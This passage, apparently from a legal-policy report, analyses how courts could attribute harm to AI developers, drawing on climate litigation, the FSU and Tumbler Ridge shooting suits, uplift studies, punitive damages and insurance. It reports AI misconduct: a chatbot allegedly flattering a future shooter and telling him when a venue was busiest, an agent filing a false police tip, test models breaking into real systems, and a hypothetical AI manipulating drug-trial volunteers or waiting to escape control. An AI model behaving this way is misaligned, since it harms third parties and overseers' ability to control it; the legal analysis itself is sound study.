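Courts would have to decide when to start counting emissions. Callahan and Mankin calculated the losses due to a hypothetical emitter responsible for 5% of the world's emissions. Counting from 1850, the losses came to $4.2 trillion. They fell to $3.3 trillion if the count began in 1977, when ExxonMobil made its first reported successful projection of global warming, and to $2.5 trillion if it began in 1990, around the time scientists reached a consensus on climate change.

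Companies can fairly object to paying for emissions that nobody knew were harmful, and the Hamm court agreed that foreseeability must be judged at the time of the emission. RWE argued that nobody could have been expected to foresee the danger before the UN climate convention of 1992. The judges replied that, even if that were true, RWE could still be liable for what it had emitted since, although they left open whether that smaller amount would be significant enough.

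Companies also say that consumers share responsibility because they chose to burn the fuel and benefited from it. Callahan and Mankin answer that customers have already paid the companies for those benefits, and that a medicine's usefulness does not excuse a manufacturer that fails to warn of its side effects. They add that the people worst affected by heat have often benefited least from fossil fuels.

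Tracing climate damage to one emitter does not settle how to divide compensation among several. A mining company, a power station and a factory using the electricity could all count as sources of the same tonne of carbon dioxide. If each paid a full share for it, claimants would collect three times, so courts that divide damages by share would need a rule for counting each tonne once. Lliuya's case was simpler because RWE's own subsidiaries had burned the fuel, and the judges held that he could sue one contributor without pursuing the others.

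The local effects are the hardest to prove. Callahan and Mankin estimate that Chevron's emissions cost Russia $2.8 billion in the 2010 heatwave, but their 90% range runs from a gain of $1 billion to a loss of $7.7 billion. They argue that courts do not need as much certainty as scientists usually want before reporting a result. A judge who only has to decide whether a loss is more likely than not could accept an estimate whose range includes zero.

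That reply works better for a country's income than for one building. The study applies an average relationship between heat and growth to each region, and Callahan and Mankin accept that some claims, such as a claim for the cost of adapting a town to rising seas, could need other methods. Lliuya would have needed evidence about the rock and ice above one lake, and the court preferred its own experts on that question.

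## How harm is traced to an AI developer

A claimant can often use a chatbot's records to identify which developer's model gave an answer, to whom and when. This avoids a problem in climate cases, where nobody can tell which company's carbon dioxide melted a particular glacier and claimants have to estimate a company's share of the worldwide total. Linking the chatbot's answer to the harm is more difficult, because an answer usually hurts someone only if a person acts on it, whereas carbon dioxide warms the air whatever people decide to do next. Another company may also have altered the model or built it into its own product.

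A person suing an AI developer has to show which model was involved, what it produced, what the user or agent then did, and what would have happened otherwise.

### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded several others at Florida State University. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a student there, who has pleaded not guilty, according to PBS. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was killed, sued OpenAI and Ikner in May 2026. Survivors including Madison Askins, Elizabeth Mall and Reese Gourley have also sued OpenAI. *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026) reported Gourley's suit in August.

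Florida police obtained Ikner's chat logs, so there should be little dispute about what ChatGPT wrote. It may be less clear which model wrote it, since OpenAI offered both GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 that spring. Mall alleges that OpenAI released the model Ikner used without enough safety testing, so she will have to show which model answered him and that more testing would have changed its answers.

Joshi alleges in her complaint that ChatGPT contributed to the attack through information, encouragement and an omission. She alleges that it identified two guns from photographs Ikner uploaded, explained how to use them, and told him roughly how many victims a school shooting needs to make national news. Ikner also asked when the student union was busiest, and ChatGPT answered that it was weekday lunchtimes, from about 11:30. The attack began at around 11:57. Joshi further alleges that ChatGPT encouraged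 Ikner by flattering him over several months and feeding his delusions. The alleged omission is that the system did not send the conversation to a human reviewer when Ikner asked, on the day of the attack, what would happen if there were a mass shooting at the university.

### Would it have happened anyway?

Mall's complaint makes the strongest claim, that Ikner "would have been unable" to carry out the attack without ChatGPT. That is hard to believe if the claim rests only on the information ChatGPT gave him. A student at the university probably knew that the union was busy at lunchtime. The guns came from Ikner's stepmother, and instructions for common guns are easy to find. By Joshi's own account, the shotgun failed to fire and Ikner went back for a handgun, so the advice about the shotgun may not have led to any injuries.

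A chatbot's encouragement is harder to replace than its information, because sources such as gun manuals don't offer a lonely person companionship. A British criminal case gives the claimants some support. In 2021 police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, who had entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow to kill the Queen. Chail had told a companion chatbot about the plan, and it had replied that this was "very wise". *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) reports that the sentencing judge found the chatbot's encouragement to be part of the reason for the crime. But the judge did not have to decide whether the chatbot's maker was liable, or whether Chail would have gone to Windsor without the chatbot.

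To show that the omission caused the harm, Joshi would have to prove that a reviewer would have recognised the danger and called the police, and that the police would have stopped the attack. Ikner reached the campus at about 11:00, so a warning based on that morning's messages would have left less than an hour. A warning based on the earlier conversations would have left more time, but those conversations were more ambiguous.

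Joshi alleges, more cautiously than Mall, that ChatGPT's unsafe condition was "a substantial factor in causing the harm", as quoted by CyberScoop. She must still meet the but-for test. Under Florida's standard jury instruction, negligence must contribute substantially to the loss, so that jurors can reasonably say the loss would not have happened without it.

The suits over the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, raise the same question with better evidence about what OpenAI knew. OpenAI banned the attacker's account in June 2025, eight months before the attack, and she opened another. British Columbia, which is also suing, alleges that the company's leaders rejected a staff recommendation to tell the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. These claimants can point to months in which OpenAI could have warned the police, while Joshi may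 be able to point to less than an hour. They still need evidence of what Canadian police would have done with the warning. OpenAI wants Canadian courts to hear the cases. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the company's argument that the shooting involves local policing, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools. At trial, OpenAI could point to each of these as another reason the attack was not prevented.

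凤凰网's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives OpenAI's figures from the logs. The company says ChatGPT refused the attacker's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. After she complained about the new model and said she would use other AI tools, her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90%. This is the substitution argument again, now with a record of one user threatening to switch.

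The figures also help the claimants. A system that refused someone 1,800 times had repeatedly detected a problem, which makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that it could not have foreseen violence. The number of refusals also matters little if even one answer gave real help. The logs should settle some of these questions. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep them all sealed, though conversations about making weapons will stay sealed for now, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

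### When someone else's crime breaks the chain

Even if the attack would not have happened without ChatGPT, OpenAI can argue that the gunman's decision to kill was the real cause. Lawyers call such a decision an intervening cause, or a superseding cause if it ends the defendant's liability. A crime is more likely to end liability if the defendant could not have foreseen it, but it does not end liability if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a locksmith who leaves a customer's front door open cannot avoid liability by blaming the burglar, because burglary is the risk that made leaving the door open careless.

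Florida's Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to a gun sale. A man who had been drinking heavily bought a rifle at a Kmart and shot his former girlfriend, Deborah Kitchen. The court held in 1997 that a shop could be liable for selling a gun to someone it knew, or should have known, was drunk. In 2002, a federal appeal court rejected liability in a case brought by the families of three pupils shot dead by a 14-year-old schoolmate in Kentucky. The families had sued the makers of violent games, a film and websites he had used. The court found that the companies could not have foreseen the murders, and that his decision to kill would have broken the chain of causation in any case.

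ChatGPT falls between the shop assistant and the film. Like the shop assistant, it responded to what one customer said, whereas the film's makers knew nothing about the boy. But the shop assistant was a person who could see the buyer, and probably nobody at OpenAI read Ikner's messages before the attack.

In its answer to Joshi, as Law360 summarises it, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Joshi said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that "it was only a matter of time before it happened again". They could both be right, because a company with hundreds of millions of users can predict that a few will plan violence without knowing who they are. That general knowledge is enough to support a claim that OpenAI should have built better safeguards against violent planning, since a shooting is the kind of harm those safeguards are meant to prevent.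 It is not enough to support a claim that OpenAI should have called the police about Ikner, which depends on what the company knew or should have noticed about him.

If Joshi wins, the gunman's guilt may not greatly reduce the damages OpenAI owes. In another 1997 case, about a shooting in a shop's car park, Florida's Supreme Court refused to let the negligent owners shift part of the damages onto the gunman. The legislature changed that rule for property owners in 2023, and a court would have to decide whether the old rule still covers a company like OpenAI. Lliuya, by contrast, asked RWE to pay less than 0.5% of the cost of flood defences.

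### Putting a number on the model's contribution

For attacks that take more skill than a shooting, the question is usually how much the model improved the attacker's chances. Suppose people who try to build a certain weapon succeed 2% of the time without a model and 3% of the time with one. The attributable-risk formula that climate scientists use gives:

1 − 2/3 = 1/3

So one in three successful attacks by people with the model would have failed without it. A victim whose only evidence was this statistic would lose, because the model less than doubled the risk. If a court instead awarded damages in proportion to the risk, the developer would owe a third of the loss.

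The fraction of successful attacks attributable to the model is higher if the model also persuades more people to try. If 100 people would attempt the attack without the model and 200 with it, the expected number of successes rises from two to six, so two thirds of the expected successes are attributable to the model.

A developer would object to the 2% baseline. In a negligence case, courts consider what would have happened if the developer had taken reasonable care, which might mean releasing the same model with better safeguards. If those safeguards would have cut the success rate only from 3% to 2.5%, the fraction falls to one sixth. If the attacker could have used a rival's model with a 2.8% success rate, it falls to about one fifteenth.

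Figures of this kind could come from uplift studies, which give some people a model, give others only the internet, and compare how well they do. Three published trials show how far the evidence has got:

- OpenAI tested 100 people in 2024, half of them biologists with doctorates, on questions about creating a biological threat. Access to GPT-4 slightly improved the accuracy of their answers, but the difference was not statistically significant.
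- Anthropic asked people in 2025 to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet.
- The research organisation Active Site set 153 novices to work in a laboratory. In results published in 2026, about 5% of those with AI models and 7% of those without completed the main series of tasks, which was no significant difference.

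Anthropic's ratio is above two, but it measures the quality of a written plan, and a good plan can still fail in the laboratory. Active Site measured practical work, which is closer to what a court needs, but it used models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best. No experiment can ethically measure how often real attacks succeed, so an expert witness would have to extrapolate from harmless tasks.

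The attacker's own logs may also matter more than an averaged result. If the attacker had failed at one step for months and succeeded the day after a model corrected the mistake, a jury could find that the attacker would not have succeeded without the model. Lliuya had no comparable evidence about RWE's carbon dioxide.

### When an AI agent acts and nobody chose the act

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was testing the model by having it think up and perform tasks on randomly selected web pages. The company disclosed the tip on 9 October in a report on unintended actions by its models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model's instructions prohibited several kinds of action, "but the instructions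 did not rule out form submissions".

Causation is simple in the incident described in *An Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (Bonifacic, 2026). Anthropic trained the model, wrote the instructions and ran the test, and no user or criminal acted between the company and the police. But damage is missing, because the tip went to spam and, Bonifacic reports, does not seem to have diverted police resources. If detectives had believed it and arrested an innocent person, their decision would probably not have broken the chain of causation, because police can be expected to act on tips.

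The incident also shows that a log is useful only if someone reads it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor the police knew about the tip until the company found it in its own records on 28 September. Until then, the police had no obvious way to trace the tip to Anthropic.

Other incidents involved a second company. In July, Anthropic disclosed that several of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left the tests connected to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the same partner built the tests in all four cases, and that the models' instructions described a simulation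 with no internet access.

A company whose systems the models entered could sue both firms. The intrusion required both the open connection, which let the models reach real systems, and the models' behaviour. Each was therefore a but-for cause, and neither firm could escape liability by blaming the other. The firms would argue about how to divide the damages, though their contract might already settle this. As with Hugging Face, the company's claim would face an obstacle if its loss were purely financial.

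Anthropic then reran the model on the record of one incident, edited to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, although its output acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. This weakens the argument that the model misbehaved only because its instructions were false. Courts could order similar reruns in other cases if the developer had kept the original model and the full record. One rerun proves little, however, because a model can respond differently each time.

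### What a developer's own report proves

American claimants can generally use a company's own statements as evidence against it. Anthropic's reports would help prove which model acted, what its instructions were and what it did, all of which a claimant would otherwise have to obtain from the company through a court. The reports would also help prove foreseeability in later cases. After these disclosures, and OpenAI's about the attack on Hugging Face, a developer can hardly claim that an agent leaving a test environment was unforeseeable.

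Anthropic's account of the security tests does not prove that the company was careless. It called the models' conduct "misaligned", meaning that they did something their developer did not want, but it did not say that its own precautions had been unreasonable. It also described the conduct as narrow in scope and said that the models had never tried to hide the evidence. A claimant should treat those conclusions as the company's opinion and ask for the transcripts.

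After the October findings, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Federal rules of evidence generally do not let a claimant use a later safety measure to prove that a company was negligent earlier, because allowing this would discourage improvements. But a claimant can use the measure to show that the precaution was possible, if the company disputes that.

### Who is liable for an agent that a customer runs

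Anthropic ran its own tests, but most agents work for customers. Krook warns of a "responsibility gap", in which neither the user nor the developer can predict what the agent will do, and the agent is not a legal person. The problem is worse in criminal law, Krook's main subject, because it usually requires a guilty mind. Negligence requires only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, so a developer need not have predicted the exact act. California's AB 316 also bars the defense that the AI acted on its own.

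The main dispute is likely to be over who should have prevented the harm. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes drawing a graph of everyone who influenced an AI agent, including the developer, any company that retrained the model, the business that deployed it and the user. The court would then examine the agent's goals, its capacity to predict consequences and its safeguards as evidence of what those parties intended, foresaw and did to prevent harm. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy protected material on a huge scale. The user's request was innocent, so a court using the graph would ask who let the agent create others and who should have restricted what they copied. The graph would not show how much each decision contributed to the harm, so a jury would still have to estimate that.

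An AI agent can also bring a person back into the causal chain by hiring someone for a physical task. Krook describes websites that agents use to do this. Someone who delivers a parcel for an agent without knowing what is inside has not chosen to commit a crime, so the delivery is unlikely to count as a superseding cause.

### Open-weight models and several developers

Harm is harder to trace to a developer that publishes its model's weights. A criminal can run the model on a private computer, where the developer keeps no log. Unless police seize that computer, the victim may never learn which model the criminal used. Anyone with some technical skill can also retrain a published model to remove its safeguards, merge it with another, or use its answers to train a new one, which can make it unclear whose model the result is.

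The developer would argue that whoever removed the safeguards broke the chain of causation. That argument is weak if the developer knew, as all developers now do, that people routinely remove safeguards from published models. The claimant could say that a careful developer would have tested the model with its safeguards removed, because some people would use it that way. The developer's better defence is that publishing the model may have made no difference to the attacker, if several equally capable models were already free to download.

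Market-share liability would not help much when the model involved cannot be identified, because it suits identical products and models differ in what they can do and what they refuse. The Californian case *Summers v Tice* (1948) may be more useful. Two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, who was hit in the eye and could not tell whose shot it was. The court held both liable unless one could prove that the other had fired the shot. If an attacker had asked two carelessly safeguarded models for the same help and the record of which one answered was lost, a court could likewise put the burden of proof on the two developers. It would be much less willing to do so with twenty possible models, because most of them would probably have played no part.

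Several models may also work together in one product. In a pharmacy's ordering system, for example, one company's model might read prescriptions, another's might check the doses, and a third company's software might connect them. If the first model misread a dose, the second did not catch the error, and a patient died, both failures would have been necessary for the death. Both developers could therefore be liable if they had been careless, as could the third company if it had combined the models without testing them together. But each company may hold only its own part of the record, and the patient's family would need all of it to reconstruct what happened.

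### Harms with no identifiable victim

Mass persuasion and job loss present the same difficulties as climate attribution, without its advantages. Suppose an experiment shows that talking to a certain chatbot moves 3 voters in every 100 towards one candidate. If millions of people used the chatbot during an election, the experiment would show that it had probably influenced the election, but not which voters it had influenced. Scientists can divide climate damage among emitters by adding up the tonnes of carbon dioxide each released, but persuasion has no such unit. The effect of one chatbot also depends on what people hear from other chatbots, newspapers and each other.

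Job losses are easier to count. If 1,000 translators lost their work and economists attributed 300 of the losses to AI, a court could in theory award each translator 30% of their lost income and divide the cost among developers. But the claim would still fail, even with better statistics, because employers decided to cut the jobs, the loss is purely financial, and the law does not usually protect anyone from a competitor that does the same work more cheaply.

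## Suing over a catastrophe that has not happened

A chat log or a rerun of a model can help trace harm to a developer only after the harm has happened. Someone suing to prevent a catastrophe has to prove that it is likely enough for a court to act now.

Courts sometimes order people to prevent harm before anyone is hurt. English lawyers call this kind of order a *quia timet* injunction, Latin for "because he fears", and the claimant usually has to show that serious harm is imminent. In 1981 the Supreme Court of Illinois made a company close a toxic waste dump above an abandoned coal mine in the village of Wilsonville and remove the waste. The state had licensed the dump, but the judges accepted expert evidence that the ground would probably sink and release the chemicals. One judge added that courts should act on a lower probability of harm if the possible harm is severe enough.

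If courts generally accepted that principle, a small chance of an AI catastrophe might be enough to support a lawsuit. Germany's Constitutional Court has accepted a version of it, though in cases where it ruled against the people who feared a disaster.

### Kalkar and the risks citizens must accept

In December 1972 German authorities issued the first construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. This type of reactor makes plutonium as it runs. The owner of a farm less than a mile away sued to have the permit revoked. One of the courts that heard the case thought parliament should have set more concrete rules for such a dangerous technology, and referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

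In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the German Constitutional Court upheld the Atomic Energy Act, which allowed a licence only if the operator took every precaution necessary in light of current science and technology. The court took this to mean that an accident must be as unlikely as possible, and even less likely if its consequences would be worse. But a regulator could license a reactor even if nobody could rule out an accident with absolute certainty. German lawyers call the remaining risk the residual risk, and citizens have to accept it as part of living in a technological society.

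The court left the decision to develop breeder reactors to parliament and the government because it had no legal criteria for making it. The Kalkar reactor was finished in the 1980s, but the state government refused to let it operate. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close all German nuclear plants by the end of 2022. In *A Farewell to Residual Risk?*, Kersten (2012) reports that the government's ethics commission thought the risks were the same as before, but that more people now saw them as real. This suggests that whether a risk is acceptable depends on politics as well as science.

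### Two attempts to stop the Large Hadron Collider

The German Constitutional Court (2010) applied the Kalkar principles to the fear of a more extreme catastrophe. A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN's Large Hadron Collider, believed that the collider could create tiny black holes that would grow and destroy the Earth, possibly within five years. She wanted Germany, a member of CERN, to press for a limit on the collider's energy until someone had disproved the danger by experiment.

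The court's threshold was surprisingly favourable to her. It said that the greater the possible harm to life or health, the lower the probability at which the state must act. Scientists must be able to rule out an "apocalyptic" result of a research project for all practical purposes. If such a result is a plausible possibility that scientists discuss or cannot completely exclude, the state must take suitable precautions and must not help create the danger.

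She lost because she could not explain coherently how the disaster would happen. Most scientists thought the danger impossible, partly because cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in the atmosphere without harm. Even the few who disagreed claimed only that nobody had refuted their theories. She had not published some of her own additions to those theories or worked them out even in outline. The judges held that the size of the feared harm did not excuse these gaps, since otherwise anyone could stop any experiment by predicting the end of the world. A German court later also rejected the claim of danger, relying on CERN's safety reports, according to Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*.

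The court contrasted her claim with the nuclear cases, in which everyone agreed that radioactivity could kill and the only dispute was whether engineers could control it. AI falls somewhere in between. Many leading researchers think a system could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, and have published detailed arguments about how. Others think the idea is far-fetched. But models have already broken out of test environments and attacked real computers, so part of the mechanism is no longer hypothetical. A German claimant who relied on this evidence could probably meet the standard that the woman in Zurich failed to meet.

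That would show only that the German state had to take precautions, not that a developer owed anyone a duty. The court would leave the choice of precautions to the government unless the government had done nothing or its measures were plainly inadequate, and Germany could cite the EU's AI Act in its defence.

Two other opponents of the collider had already sued. Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider* identifies them as Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), they asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii to stop CERN and several American agencies from operating the machine. The judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction.

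Wagner appealed to the Ninth Circuit and lost again in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010). The court required "some credible threat of harm" and found that Wagner had alleged, at most, that the experiments had "potential adverse consequences". It did not examine the physics or say how probable a threat must be to count as credible. It also held that an order against the American government would change nothing. The United States had helped pay for the collider, but it was only an observer on CERN's council, and nobody had properly served CERN.

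Someone who sues a Californian developer in California avoids that second problem, because the court can give orders to the company creating the risk. The first problem remains, because other federal judges are likely to be just as sceptical of a general fear, even though the ruling does not bind them.

### The neighbours of a nuclear plant

Residents of villages near Beznau II, a Swiss nuclear plant, had a more specific complaint. In December 1994 the Swiss government extended the plant's licence by ten years despite more than 18,400 objections, nearly all of them photocopies. The residents had an expert report that criticised the plant's emergency cooling, fire protection and backup power. Swiss law did not let them challenge the licence in court, and they argued that this violated their right to a hearing under the European Convention on Human Rights.

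In *Athanassoglou and Others v. Switzerland* (2000), the European Court of Human Rights rejected the residents' claim by 12 votes to 5. They had a right to a hearing only if the nuclear plant put each of them in serious, specific and, above all, imminent danger, and the majority thought their report did not show this. Swiss regulators had approved the plant, and later inspections by international experts had been largely favourable. The majority also saw the case as partly an attack on nuclear power itself, and said that each country should decide how to regulate nuclear power through its democratic processes.

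The five dissenting judges replied that it is "virtually impossible" to prove imminent danger from an inherently dangerous installation, because nobody foresaw past disasters. Their objection applies at least as well to AI, because a developer may not know what a new model can do until after training it, whereas a reactor has a known design and a safety record.

The ruling concerned access to a court, not the state's duty to protect life, but it shows how hard it is to win a case before an accident. Maşallah Öneryıldız also relied on an expert's warning, but he sued after the rubbish tip in Istanbul had exploded. The applicants in the Naples case did not have to prove that the pollution had made them ill, but the waste was already in the ground. Someone who sued over AI before any comparable event would be in much the same position as the residents near Beznau.

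### Climate evidence and AI evidence

Governments have already accepted that climate change is dangerous, so climate claimants do not have to persuade judges of it. The table compares the evidence available to climate claimants with that available to AI claimants.

| What a court looks for | Climate change | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific agreement | IPCC reports, whose summaries governments approve line by line | The International AI Safety Report, which describes expert disagreement |
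| Something to measure | Tonnes of greenhouse gases and degrees of warming | Computing power and test scores, which do not measure danger directly |
| An agreed limit | The Paris Agreement: well below 2°C, with efforts towards 1.5°C | None |
| Damage so far | Worse heatwaves, melting glaciers and rising seas | Smaller incidents, but no catastrophe |

The International AI Safety Report could prove that serious scientists consider the dangers plausible, and that the governments that backed it have been warned. The woman in Zurich had no comparable evidence. But the report could not prove how likely a catastrophe is, or that a particular company's model would cause one.

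Expert surveys give widely varying probabilities of an AI catastrophe. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control, but more than a third gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. In a forecasting tournament a year earlier, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median among people with an unusually good record of predicting events was 0.38%.

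Even the lowest of these figures is far higher than the 1 in 200,000 chance of skin cancer that helped an environmental group obtain standing in 2006. But scientists could base that estimate on what they knew about ozone, sunlight and cancer, while nobody can check the AI estimates against past catastrophes. A federal judge must exclude expert testimony that does not rest on reliable methods, so a developer would probably challenge the surveys on that ground. The surveys would be more useful as evidence that the fear is common among experts than as a measurement of the risk.

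Developers' own statements can prove what they knew. In 2023 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A claimant could cite it if one of these companies argued that nobody could have foreseen a catastrophe. However, the statement would not show that any existing model was dangerous, and the companies could say they had future systems or less careful competitors in mind.

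The reports that developers publish on individual models are better evidence, because they describe what a particular system did in tests. For example, Anthropic admitted that it could not rule out Claude Opus 4 helping people make weapons. But the same reports also describe the company's safeguards and usually conclude that the model is safe enough to release. A developer would rely on that conclusion, and the claimant would need an independent expert to show it was wrong.

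### The extinction testimony in Musk v OpenAI

A federal trial in 2026 gave some idea of how a judge might handle such evidence. Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its charitable purpose by turning the organization into a for-profit company. His only expert witness on the technology was Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who has long worked on AI safety.

On 30 April Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers barred Russell from discussing extinction or catastrophe because the claims concerned a charitable trust, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said, though she added that a federal court might hold such a trial one day. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* reports that Russell was still able to tell the jury about other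 dangers, including cybersecurity threats, misalignment and the risks of a winner-take-all race.

The ruling was mainly about relevance, so it would not prevent similar testimony in a case about whether a developer had endangered the public. But some of the judge's remarks suggest she also doubted the evidence. She said Russell could testify to the risks she had "found credible", and when Musk's lawyer insisted that extinction was a real risk, she answered, "I believe you may believe that." A claimant whose whole case depended on that risk would have to overcome the same doubt.

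### Why compensation deters poorly

If courts will not act before a catastrophe, the threat of having to pay damages afterwards might still make developers careful, but it is a weak deterrent for the worst cases. After human extinction, nobody would be left to sue, and even a lesser disaster could stop the courts from functioning. Even if the courts survived, the developer could go bankrupt long before it had paid everyone.

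Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people. At $10 million for each death, the loss would be $10 trillion, so the expected loss is $1 billion a year. But if the company and its insurers could pay only $100 billion, the company would expect to pay $10 million a year, or 1% of the expected loss. It would have no financial reason to spend $100 million a year on a safeguard that halved the risk, although the safeguard would prevent $500 million of expected loss a year. Economists call such a defendant judgment-proof.

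### Weil's proposal for punitive damages

Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risk when their models cause smaller harms that reveal it. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of an AI system that runs a trial of a dangerous drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. Neither the drug company nor the developer wanted this. Ordinary damages would compensate the victims, but the case also reveals that the developer trained a system that deceives people to reach its goals. A more capable system with the same fault might wait until it could do far more damage, so Weil would have the court add punitive damages for the risk of that larger disaster.

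The total of these awards should match the part of the loss that nobody could collect after a catastrophe. The average award is then:

punitive damages = (loss from the catastrophe − what the company could pay) ÷ number of warning cases expected for each catastrophe

In the example, the uncollectable part of the loss is $10 trillion minus $100 billion, or $9.9 trillion. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance each year of a warning case like the drug trial. Warning cases would then outnumber catastrophes by 1,000 to 1, and the punitive award in each would be $9.9 billion. The company would expect to pay $990 million a year in punitive damages, which, added to the $10 million it already expected to pay, makes the full $1 billion. If the safeguard halved the chance of warning cases as well as catastrophes, it would save the company $500 million a year, and the company would buy it.

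The method fails if warnings are rare. With only 10 warnings for each catastrophe, the award would be $990 billion, almost ten times what the company could pay. Weil accepts this limit and suggests that if warnings prove unlikely, governments may need to approve models before release, as they do medicines. The limit is a serious weakness because the most dangerous kind of system might be one that behaves well until it has a chance to escape human control, and so gives few warnings or none.

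### Constitutional limits and uncertain numbers

American constitutional law is a more immediate obstacle. In *State Farm v Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court overturned an award of $145 million in punitive damages to a couple who had received $1 million in compensation. The Court said few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the drug trial's victims suffered $10 million of harm, they could probably receive no more than about $90 million in punitive damages, less than 1% of what the formula requires.

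Weil's supporters could cite *TXO v Alliance* (1993), in which the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for an actual loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But in *Philip Morris v Williams* (2007), a case brought by a smoker's widow, the Court explained that only potential harm to the person suing counts. It also held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for injuring people outside the case. A volunteer in the drug trial would be seeking punitive damages for a danger to a million other people.

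State law is another obstacle, because most states allow punitive damages only for malice, recklessness or similarly bad conduct. California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Weil wants developers to pay punitive damages even if they took reasonable care, so courts or legislatures would have to relax these state rules, though they could not relax the constitutional limits.

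Another objection is that someone has to invent the numbers. If an expert persuaded the jury that the yearly chance of catastrophe was 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the award in the example would rise from $9.9 billion to $99 billion. The forecasting tournament's two median estimates differ by a factor of about eight. Courts accept rough estimates, such as what an injured child would have earned as an adult, but they can base that estimate on the earnings of millions of other people. Weil agrees that courts would need better ways to estimate these risks and wants safety researchers to develop them.

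### When insurance reduces risk

Insurance could give developers a reason to be careful before a catastrophe happens, because an insurer charges for the risk every year. The insurer can also inspect a company, charge more for dangerous practices or refuse to cover them. But a company may take less care once someone else will pay for the damage, a problem known as moral hazard.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when the first effect outweighs the second. Insurers have sometimes enforced safety codes, paid for safety research and even lobbied for stricter regulation. In other cases they have charged too little to win customers, or encouraged companies to comply superficially and hide information. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has a professional interest in the subject, though the company did not fund the research.

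Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents that injure people who are not the company's customers. Users harmed by a chatbot can switch to another one, so its developer already has a commercial reason to fix it. The victims of a cyberattack on a power grid cannot put that kind of pressure on a developer. A young company is also likely to be most overconfident about rare disasters it has never experienced.

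Ordinary insurance policies typically exclude these catastrophic risks. Trout therefore proposes a law that would make the few leading developers insure against them, preferably through a single specialised insurer they jointly own. A single insurer would not have to lower its prices or standards to compete. It would also have a reason to pay for safety research that benefits every developer but that no one company wants to fund alone. Developers could not meet the requirement through a "pure captive", an insurer that covers only the company that owns it.

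The United States already requires the nuclear power industry to carry insurance, but the Price-Anderson Act caps the industry's liability at the amount of insurance available to it. Kierans and colleagues point out that this arrangement helps victims get paid quickly but doesn't limit how much damage an accident can do. Weil thinks such a cap makes sense only if the aim is to compensate victims, not to prevent disasters.

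An insurer also caps what it will pay. If the cap were $100 billion, the insurer would lose the same amount from a $200 billion disaster as from one that killed a million people, so it would have little extra financial reason to prevent the worse one. Weil's proposed punitive damages would not easily give it that reason, because California and several other states do not let insurers pay them.

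## What courts have ordered and what they could order an AI developer to do

Insurance premiums and punitive damages change the cost of carelessness, but the developer still decides how careful to be. An injunction lets a judge make part of that decision. Courts ordered a 25% emissions cut in *Urgenda* and a 45% cut by Shell, which was overturned on appeal. Both orders set a result and let the defendant choose the method. In 2026 a French court left an oil company more freedom than those orders did, and a Dutch court left xAI less.

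### TotalEnergies must complete its plan

Since 2017, France's vigilance law has required the country's largest companies to publish a plan that identifies the serious risks they create for people and the environment and sets out reasonable measures to prevent harm. If a plan falls short, a court can order the company to comply. The press release *Jugement du 25 juin 2026* (Tribunal judiciaire de Paris, 2026) explains that the law does not make companies responsible for climate change as a whole, but that each should act according to its own situation.

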